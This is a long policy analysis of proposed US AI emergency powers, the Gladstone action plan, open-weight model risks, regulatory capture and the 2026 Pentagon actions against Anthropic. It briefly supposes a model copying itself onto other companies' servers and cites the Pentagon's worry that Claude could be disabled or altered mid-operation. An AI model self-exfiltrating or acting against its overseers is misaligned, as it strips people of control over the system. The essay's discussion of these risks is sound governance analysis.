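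The second dispute is about weather forecasting. Chilson writes that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", while Green-Lowe says the bill explicitly exempts weather models. Mowshowitz found a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialised systems, including weather models, fraud detection, self-driving cars and search engines. The form is a light burden but not an exemption, because a developer must still submit it and an official must still accept it. Few weather models would have needed the form, since most take far less computing to train than 10²⁴ operations. A training run of that size costs about $1.4 million on the assumptions used for the university group.

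Other critics thought the fast track was too lenient. Mowshowitz argues that a system's underlying abilities matter, not the purpose its developer states, and doubts that image generators belong on the list. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, worried in a reply to Mowshowitz that a model trained for a narrow task might pick up broad abilities. Predicting supply and demand well, for instance, could require a model of much of the world, so the clause that made the bill less intrusive for forecasters might also have been its largest loophole.

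Green-Lowe's third point does not answer Chilson's charge that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe replied that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, which does not address tracking. On Mowshowitz's reading, the criteria for a permit did include knowing customers' real identities, but officials would have weighed this with other factors and could not have rejected an open model automatically.

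Green-Lowe's short letter did not dispute the seizure powers. It also did not answer Chilson's complaints about Congress, the courts and the agency's funding, which all concern who could have corrected the agency if it went wrong.

### Reissuing rules that Congress had rejected

Chilson claims that the bill tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act. That law gives Congress 60 days to review a new agency rule under special procedures, and the rule loses all force if a resolution of disapproval becomes law (Senate record, congress.wiki, 2026). The agency then cannot reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" (bankregblog, *Substantially the Same*).

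The bill would have let the administrator skip the usual waiting period before a rule took effect if waiting would leave a major security risk uncontained, but it expressly preserved Congress's right to cancel the rule afterwards. Existing law already gives the president a similar waiver for emergencies, which the bill would have passed to the administrator.

The next paragraph of the bill is much harder to defend. Under it, a new rule would not count as substantially the same as a rejected one if it changed "at least one material threshold or material consequence by at least 20%". Suppose the agency required a permit for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Congress cancelled the rule. The administrator could reissue it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10²⁵, otherwise unchanged. Compute thresholds usually differ by factors of ten, so a 20% increase would exempt hardly anyone.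 The administrator could even lower the threshold to 8 × 10²⁴, making the new rule stricter than the one Congress rejected.

The waiver makes this worse because the reissued rule could take effect immediately and stay in force while Congress reconsidered it. Congress would then need to pass another resolution, and a president who had chosen the administrator and supported the rule would probably veto that resolution.

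Mowshowitz, who defends most of the bill, thinks Chilson is right about this clause and would remove it. Instead, an agency would declare when a new rule may resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could reject it again or change its mind and accept it. This would address the drafters' legitimate worry that a rule similar to a rejected one may be sensible once the technology has changed.

Another clause addressed the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. The bill stated that Congress intended to delegate this authority and directed courts to interpret the Act broadly. A statute written for AI would at least avoid the complaint critics made about Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. But an instruction to interpret the Act broadly is a poor substitute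 for listing the powers. Combined with the catch-all clause, it would have encouraged judges to accept measures that no legislator had considered.

### Courts, severability and fines

The bill also barred courts from weakening or setting aside a new rule that made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the court's change would pose no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded the authority the Act gave. That standard is higher than the one in most civil cases, where a party need only show that its claim is more likely than not to be true.

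Suppose the agency lowered a permit threshold after misreading a study. Under ordinary law, a developer could ask a court to set the rule aside as arbitrary because the agency had misunderstood important evidence. Under the bill, the developer would have had to prove that removing the rule would be safe, which means proving a negative about models nobody has built yet. Mowshowitz dislikes the clause but considers its two exceptions reasonable. The second exception is reasonable, but the first would hardly ever help anybody.

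The clause protected rules that tightened requirements but not rules that loosened them. Chilson cites another provision that would have made it hard for the administrator to "weaken or loosen" existing rules, and Mowshowitz notes that the yearly review of thresholds covered only whether they were adequate, not whether they were still necessary. The statute itself would have created the ratchet that critics usually infer from history. As written, though, the standard of review applied only to rules, so it would not have protected an emergency shutdown order in court.

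Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, objected to the Act's severability clause, which sets out what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it. He wrongly summarized the clause as saying that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution", so no court could strike down the Act. The drafters warned that even a brief interruption in enforcement could be catastrophic. They then provided that the rest of the Act would stay in force unless keeping it would make the security risks worse. This is in one respect weaker than a standard clause, because it invites a court to strike down more of the law when the remainder would do harm.

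The last sentence of the clause was a strange request that judges amend an unconstitutional provision so that it reduced security risks as far as the Constitution permitted. Mowshowitz likes the idea and applies it to the 2012 case on Barack Obama's health law, in which the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to buy insurance as a tax. If the Court had found that the requirement was not a tax, a clause like this would have let the judges make it one. Mowshowitz accepts that American law does not normally allow this. Courts can refuse to enforce a provision, but replacing it is the legislature's job. If a judge found that the power to seize weights lacked a proper warrant procedure, the clause would have had that judge invent one, and companies would have learned the rules only at the end of the lawsuit.

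Chilson reports that the agency would have funded itself from the fines and fees it imposed. Many regulators charge fees, and in May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. But an agency that keeps the fines it imposes has a reason to find violations, and Congress cannot restrain it by cutting its budget. Sending the fines to the Treasury would remove that incentive, and a yearly vote on the budget would restore Congress's control.

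### Is a permit for model weights a prior restraint?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, in a single sentence on social media, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz complained in response that libertarian critics denounce every bill in the same terms. Chilson gives that complaint some support by treating a California bill as similarly authoritarian while admitting that its language was milder. But the complaint is not an adequate answer to the constitutional objection, which applies mainly to the permits developers would have needed even without an emergency.

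The best precedent for Duffield is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program. American export rules treated such software as a weapon, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, and this requirement gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines or court review.

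Unlike the encryption rules at issue in *Bernstein*, the model bill would eventually have let a rejected applicant go to court, but it had similar problems with official discretion and deadlines. Panels of three randomly chosen officials would have scored each application, and the factors included the applicant's "reputation". Mowshowitz thought this could be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit. The panels had 60 days to decide, but the bill allowed for the possibility that the agency would miss that deadline.

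It is less clear how far the ruling extends to model weights. The panel stressed that people read source code, and it did not decide whether the same protection applied to a program's machine-readable version. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an author's opinion. Researchers study them, but most people who download them want to run the model. *Bernstein* is also weak authority, because the full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide.

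In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court considered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that even machine-readable code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting the program because the law targeted what the program did when someone ran it. A government defending a rule on model weights would rely heavily on this distinction. It would argue that the rule targets what a model can do, such as hack into a power station, and not what its weights express.

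*United States v. Progressive*, the 1979 case about the hydrogen bomb article, is the best precedent for the other side. The judge blocked the article after finding that publication could cause immediate and irreparable harm, and relied on a statute Congress wrote to protect nuclear secrets. If officials could show that a particular model would guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, they could ask a court to block the release of its weights on similar grounds. They might even have a better case, since a model, unlike an article, can answer questions and correct a user's mistakes. But *Progressive* was one trial judge's preliminary order, and no appeals court reviewed it. Because it concerned a single article that experts had examined, it doesn't support requiring a permit for every model near the frontier.

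Neither case bears much on training. Both Bernstein and the magazine wanted to publish something, whereas a company that trains a model is running machines in its own building and may never release the result. A limit on hardware is even further from speech. The government could not rely entirely on this distinction, because the Supreme Court has also protected the means of producing speech. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A moratorium on training would be vulnerable to a legal challenge if officials imposed it because they disliked what chatbots told people about an election, but much easier to defend if they imposed it because a model had copied itself onto other companies' servers.

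Duffield's charge is therefore plausible for permits to publish weights, especially when officials can consider an applicant's reputation. It is much weaker for training and hardware. Drafters could reduce the risk by setting specific criteria and a firm deadline, and requiring the government to prove the danger. The argument has also had some influence outside the courts. Haug Partners, a law firm, quotes a 2026 White House statement that the government was not overseeing all new models, because this would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

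### Some lawful way to stop a dangerous system

Mowshowitz answers the overreach objection by asking what the president should do after deciding that an AI system is an imminent threat to national security or human survival. Asking Congress to pass a law would take too long, and the president would presumably act anyway, so the country has this power in practice whether or not a statute grants it. Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency but dislikes them more when a government "do[es] it anyway" under another name, and regards elections as the democratic check.

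History supports part of this. In 1952 the Supreme Court made Truman return steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, largely because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who took over a data centre without a statute might lose in court in the same way, but only after the takeover. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 is a closer example. According to the Cato Institute, the government suspended foreign nationals' use of the company's two newest models, and the company withdrew them from all customers to be sure of complying. Officials did not need an AI emergency law to get the models off the market. Existing powers have gaps, though, and Haug Partners doubts that a president could make developers hand over new models for review without new legislation.

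This argument, if accepted, justifies a power to stop a dangerous system, but section 16 goes much further. The argument doesn't justify letting an emergency last a year, or letting a declaration prompted by one system allow a moratorium on all of them. A moratorium would make sense if the danger came from a method that every laboratory was using, but the Act could require a president to show that first. The catch-all clause is the hardest part to justify by necessity, since the listed powers already cover permits, weights, hardware and the whole industry.

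Elections are also a weak check on this kind of power. An emergency could begin and end between two elections, and a president in a second term will not face the voters again. If a company lost its weights in the first month, a judge who could review the evidence within days would protect it better than an election in the third year.

Robins argues that nobody knows exactly what future AI systems will require, so a framework flexible enough to deal with them will probably be broad enough to abuse. Robins also thinks that some of the bill's checks on the agency are too strong, and that the whole scheme depends on officials who believe in its purpose. Mowshowitz sees the same problem in the permits. Developers can find ways around precise rules, but officials who judge by the spirit of the rules can favour companies they like. Mowshowitz would keep the agency's broad discretion but replace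 more of the scoring with clear requirements. Other suggestions include raising the 10²⁴ threshold and softening the rules on civil liability.

### The 2025 version

In April 2025, the Center published a revised bill, the Responsible AI Act, with a much narrower scope. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow systems of limited use (Center for AI Policy, 2025). On the assumptions used for the university group, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 700 times the first bill's registration threshold. These exemptions largely settled the argument about weather models.

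As training became cheaper, though, a fixed dollar threshold would have exempted increasingly capable models, as a fixed compute threshold does. The second bill might eventually have missed some harmful models, while the first would have covered many that were harmless.

Developers would also have needed independent auditors to confirm their safeguards before deploying a model. A new federal office would have reviewed the audits and could have demanded more safeguards before issuing a permit. Outside auditors make it harder for officials to reject a company just because they dislike it. But the developer would still have needed the government's permission to release a model, so Duffield's objection would still have applied after the revision.

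The Center for AI Policy kept the emergency powers in its new bill and added procedures for using them, including compensation for innocent parties. Its 2024 list of key provisions had not mentioned such procedures. *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the bill as ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum needed to protect humanity. The Center also offered to help any office that wanted to take up only part of it.

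A statutory right to compensation is a real improvement because it would cover some losses that the Constitution does not. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but courts often refuse to treat a temporary closure as a taking, as many businesses found when they sued over pandemic shutdowns. How much the government owed under the statute would depend on who counted as innocent. A developer whose model turned out to be safe would have an obvious claim, but a cloud company whose chips officials had taken or a hospital that relied on a suspended model might have one too. If all of them could claim, a general moratorium would be enormously expensive, and a president would have a strong reason to shut down a single system instead.

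## The Gladstone action plan, open models and the protection of large companies

The Center for AI Policy wrote its model bill to match one part of a plan by Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs American officials on AI. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) sets out that plan, which was written under a $250,000 contract with the US State Department. It proposes legal limits on training, licences for frontier developers and possible prison terms for people who publish the weights of powerful models. Open-source advocates object to the limits on publication. Other critics worry that licensing would protect the companies already at the frontier.

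### What Gladstone recommended

The State Department's nonproliferation bureau commissioned the action plan in late 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and Gladstone published it in March 2024. Its first page states that the plan does not reflect the government's views, though newspapers often called it a government report.

Harris and colleagues wanted the executive branch to impose interim safeguards within one to three years. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to license the development and deployment of advanced systems. They also asked Congress to define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents that could do irreversible harm to national security. Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* describes these as powers to suspend licences, order precautions or, at the extreme, halt all frontier work. Companies could sue for their losses if the order later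 proved unjustified.

The limits on training would depend on what the plan calls a breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train a system equal to the best existing one from scratch. Regulators would choose how much warning time they wanted and set the limits to provide it. The plan's example aims for a breakout timeline of 18 months to reach GPT-4's level, under worst-case assumptions.

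On Mowshowitz's reading, the example divides models into tiers by training compute. Extra duties start at 10²³ operations, which would cost about $140,000 on the assumptions used for the university group. At 10²⁴ or more, developers would have to guard the weights, and presumably could not publish them. At 10²⁵ or more, they could not train the model for the time being. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the top tier would have covered a product that millions of people were already using.

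According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the plan also suggests that the new agency consider blocking publication of methods that make training more efficient, much as MIRI's draft treaty later did. The plan concedes that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable.

### Critics of the evidence and the thresholds

Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people over thirteen months. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, says in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that these included laboratory executives, safety researchers, sceptics and government weapons experts, some of whom tried to find faults in the recommendations. This is a reasonable way to collect concerns, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Mowshowitz, who shares most of Gladstone's worries, notes that the most alarming testimony about laboratories' lack of precautions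 comes from three people. A sceptic could assume that they were the three most worried of the 200. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of the interviewees thought their laboratory was unprepared.

Some interviewees also put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe during 2024 at 4 to 20 per cent. None occurred, which was the more likely outcome even on the highest estimate, so it is hard to fault the forecasters, but equally hard to base law on their forecasts. Mowshowitz points out that "global and irreversible" effects could include AI swinging an election.

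Other reactions were less careful. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* quotes William Falcon, who runs an open-source AI company, as calling it "very silly" to claim that open-source AI would cause extinction, although the plan says only that publishing weights makes some dangers harder to control. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* focuses on Edouard Harris's links to people in or near effective altruism. Gladstone told VentureBeat that it had no outside funding and no affiliation with any group with a stake in the result. But the third author, Mark Beall, had left to start a political fund for AI safety laws, which he launched the day the plan came out. David Bader, a data scientist interviewed in Krietzberg (2024), *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, saw both "a lot of hype" and "a lot of real-world threats".

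Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that the compute thresholds were "solely examples", meant to show how regulators could calculate consistent limits, and that the field was moving too fast for a fixed number to last. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal, so an author should choose examples that could become law. His figure for an outright ban was at least 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the plan's example.

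The exchange bears on the charge of overreach because the plan would have let officials set the thresholds and so decide how much of the industry they controlled. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover universities, while one of 10²⁷ FLOP would have covered nobody in 2024.

### Why open weights move the decision earlier

The first argument for publishing a model's weights is that outside researchers can then study its internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and look for faults that the developer missed or did not disclose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes earlier research on them impossible to reproduce. But researchers usually need the training data to trace the source of a model's biases, and most open developers do not release it.

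Open weights also give users some of the control that a developer would otherwise hold. The developer of a closed model decides alone what it will and won't do, while users of an open model can change its behaviour, adapt it to a neglected language or run it on a hospital's own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. They can also keep using it if the developer raises prices or goes out of business.

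But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. A developer can delete the file from its website, and the main distribution sites may do the same, but people can still use and share existing copies. In March 2023 Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights soon reached the public.

If a company runs a model only on its own servers, officials can wait for evidence of danger before using an emergency power to order the company to switch it off. For an open model, that order would come too late. To be sure of stopping every dangerous open model, a government has to act before the weights are public, when there is no emergency and the only evidence is test results and forecasts. An emergency regime that covers open models therefore tends to become a permanent requirement to get permission before publishing, which raises the constitutional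 problems that Duffield identified in the model bill.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* made the political case for open models in 2023. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They admitted that people can abuse open models, as they can closed ones, but called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can protect society. They also warned that hurried regulation can concentrate power.

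Some of the industry's harshest critics signed alongside a venture capital firm and several companies that give models away. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models, so they could agree that openness is valuable without settling whether a government should ever forbid a particular release. The Gladstone plan raised that question a few months later.

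### The marginal risk test

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make that question answerable. They define marginal risk as the danger of deliberate misuse that an open model adds to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if many videos already show how.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of the test. Suppose an analyst is worried that criminals will use an open model to break into hospital computers:

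1. Specify the threat: who the criminals are, how skilled they are and what they would use the model for.
2. Estimate the existing risk, for example that such a group succeeds in 30 attempts out of 100 with the tools it already has.
3. Examine existing defences, such as software updates and backups.
4. Find evidence of the difference the model makes. If the group would succeed 33 times with it, the marginal risk is three successes in 100.
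5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against those three, since the hospital can use the same model to find its own weaknesses first.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. They found that most studies had not measured marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to that of existing technology. Some showed that a model would give dangerous information but did not check whether a search engine would give it too. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk, which does not mean that the risk is small. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, but anyone who disputes the result can produce the missing comparison.

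The test allows small increases in harm to add up when developers apply it to one release after another. In the hospital example, ten successive models that each add three successes per 100 attempts would double the criminals' success rate from 30 to 60 in 100, and each would have passed because it was only slightly worse than the last. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing the success rate with each new model to the rate at a fixed earlier date.

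### The 2024 decision to monitor

Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. While the department was preparing it, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy & Technology sent a joint letter urging great caution about any regulation of publishing model weights. That summer the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which wrote the report, largely agreed. Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

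It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance for each kind of risk, and act if a threshold was crossed. The possible actions ranged from a complete ban on distributing a model to measures that don't restrict the weights, such as controls on the physical materials for a weapon. It also argued that a ban in 2024 would have given outside researchers less to study, and so prevented them from producing some of the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was wise.

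Five months after Gladstone's report, the same government's staff were giving close to the opposite advice. But NTIA accepted one of Gladstone's premises, that restrictions on open weights work best before a capability has appeared in any open model. It told officials to watch the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it, and admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. A policy of waiting for evidence depends on somebody looking for it and on the runway being long enough for officials to act.

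### Chinese open models and a short runway

By late 2026, the best open models were months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May that the gap had averaged four months since January. The gap was larger in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

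These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost half. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because some run open models through outside hosts that may degrade their performance. Even an eight-month gap would give an American regulator little time. The Commerce Department had not finished its rule on cloud customers fourteen months after proposing it.

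The leading open models are also Chinese now. Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, as the top open model for cyber capabilities. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and had to stop taking new subscribers within three days because it ran out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that such a company might give its weights away so that other firms can run the model on their own machines, which spreads it much further than Moonshot's servers would allow. Dean Ball, an OpenAI official, called a world dominated by open weights "full AI communism". Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, worries that America's bet on frontier models is losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

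An American ban on publishing weights would have much less effect under these conditions than in 2024, when Meta was the best-known publisher of open models. When TIME asked about the Gladstone plan, Greg Allen, a policy analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wondered whether the open-source community would simply move to Europe. Events in June 2026 suggest that customers may move as well. The day after the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as free of borders. Lawfare calls this a direct response. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, but it could have chosen the release date and slogan in response to the restrictions.

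### Caution about a release nobody can undo

Supporters of restriction start from the same fact as the open-source advocates but draw the opposite conclusion. A developer can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw one it has already published, so waiting is valuable when more information is on its way. "You can't take it back — you just take the damage," Edouard Harris says in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Harris calls open source "generally a wonderful phenomenon" and says Gladstone spent a long time looking for an alternative to a ban, but was persuaded by how cheaply a user with the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

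Some of the best support for this view now comes from Z.ai, a company that publishes weights. In November 2026 it produced a guide for developers of open models with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) states that open developers cannot monitor use, withdraw access or make anyone install a correction. Even harmless retraining, such as on ordinary customer-service data, can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The framework concludes that developers should set stricter test thresholds for stopping a release for open models than for closed ones, because closed models have other protections if the tests miss something.

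Tse and colleagues also limit the argument in two ways. They leave out the risk that humans lose control of AI, which was half of Gladstone's case, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. They note that the largest open models need a lot of hardware and skill to run or modify, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This gives governments a little more room to act after a release than the open-source objection assumes, because cloud companies can refuse to serve groups that rent hardware.

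Few people on either side now defend a single rule for all models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness when publishing the weights would be too dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, with more openness for models whose developers have shown them to be safe.

Concerns about irreversibility and marginal risk are more compatible than the public debate suggests. Caution makes most sense for a model clearly more capable than anything people can already download, because publishing it cannot be reversed. It makes little sense for a model that only matches one already available from Beijing. A law that banned publishing models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute would treat both alike.

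### How a safety rule can help the largest companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, a result economists call regulatory capture. A regulated company knows the subject and cares intensely about the rules, while each member of the public has only a small stake. Over time, officials hear mostly from the companies.

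Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a different mechanism in 1983. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more, even if officials are unbiased. Many costs of complying with a safety law are fixed. Writing a safety plan, hiring an auditor and guarding model weights cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

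A hypothetical rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion company's revenue and 20 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 million. The small company would have to raise its prices by a fifth to recover the money, assuming no customers left, and many would. If it closed and the large company won 40 per cent of its customers, the large company would gain $20 million in sales. If half of that were profit, it would cover the large company's compliance costs for the year.

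If the rule instead cost each company 0.1 per cent of its revenue, the small one would pay $50,000. So the objection applies to rules with large fixed costs and no exemption for small developers. An opponent of regulation needs to show that a bill has both.

The Gladstone plan would have hurt some large companies and protected others. It warned against burdening small entities, and its ceiling on training would have hurt the richest laboratories most, since only they could afford to exceed it. But a ceiling also preserves the ranking of the companies beneath it, and Mowshowitz objected that a ban at GPT-4's level could give existing models a permanent monopoly. The ban on open weights would have helped companies that sell access to closed models and hurt every small firm that builds products on free weights. It would also have hurt Meta, as The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models* points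 out.

Mowshowitz faults the plan for never discussing regulatory capture, which he considers one of the best arguments against regulating AI, though not a decisive one. Even if the first version of a law hurts the leading companies, they will have years to try to influence later versions.

Large companies are more likely than usual to influence regulation of AI, because a handful of them employ many of the people who understand frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". As a remedy, Khan proposes ordinary administrative procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone and gives reasons for its decision. Emergency powers usually let officials skip these steps. An official with two days to decide whether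 a model is dangerous will consult the large laboratories, but is unlikely to consult a startup or a university.

### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

No frontier AI law has been in force long enough to show its effect on competition. The closest well-studied comparison is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018 and imposed many fixed costs on companies of all sizes.

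In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation by recording which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They tended to drop small suppliers and keep large ones, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

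In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They conclude that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to exit, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

Both studies support the claim that a rule can unintentionally favour large companies. They are less informative about the size of the effect for AI, because the privacy law applied to almost every business that handled Europeans' data, including one-person app developers, while a frontier AI law might cover five to fifteen companies. The websites' behaviour also suggests a cause other than compliance costs, since they may have judged a famous supplier safer. That could happen with AI even under a law that exempted small developers, because a bank, for example, might prefer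 a model that the government had examined.

### Companies that ask for rules and lobby against them

Critics who suspect regulatory capture usually begin with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. OpenAI was then the market leader, and a licence would have been a larger obstacle for companies trying to catch up. But in the same hearing, Altman asked senators not to slow down small companies and open-source developers.

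OpenAI does not seem to have been set on obtaining a licensing system. Documents released soon after the hearing showed that it had lobbied European officials in 2022 against classifying general-purpose systems as high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous". That August, OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to start a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Jeremie Harris complains that big technology companies spend billions lobbying for light regulation, and this spending is hard to explain if safety laws are an industry plot.

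One explanation is that companies want a particular kind of rule. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the government to test frontier models before release. Khan read the proposal clause by clause and found that the testers could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline. The law would also override state laws on the same risks, possibly years before the federal tests existed. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid locking in "today's industry structure", but Khan compares the audits to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leaders. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a stricter system, in which the government could block or reverse a release, so the largest developers evidently disagree about which rules would suit them.

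The accusation of regulatory capture can also serve a commercial interest. Publishers of open-weight models and investors in small AI companies gain when legislators drop a safety bill because they fear it would help OpenAI.

Legislators can address much of the problem in how they write the law. Khan suggests that because there are about five frontier laboratories, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry, and could be publicly funded. Size thresholds, like those in the FRONTIER Act, can exempt small developers entirely. But exempting companies by size is hard to reconcile with the case for caution about open weights, because weights released by a small company are as permanent as those released by a large one.

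## The 2026 US actions against Anthropic under existing security powers

Until 2026, critics of emergency powers over AI had to guess how officials would use them. That year the Trump administration acted twice against Anthropic under existing security laws. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Congress had passed these laws to address tampered equipment and sensitive exports, before anyone proposed a shutdown power for frontier AI.

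### From a contract dispute to a security risk

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. According to the order, the two limits existed only as written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

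In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Dario Amodei agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the military move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the company either as a danger to the military or as indispensable.

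Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media, and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal determination followed on 3 March. Within days the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

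Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated three days after the public announcements. Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that the military would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He added that the risk had grown when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

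### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon based its decision on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025.

| | Defence law of 2011 (section 3252) | Procurement law of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tampering counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
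| Early ruling | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Left it in force on 8 April |
| Latest ruling | Struck it down on 27 August | Upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

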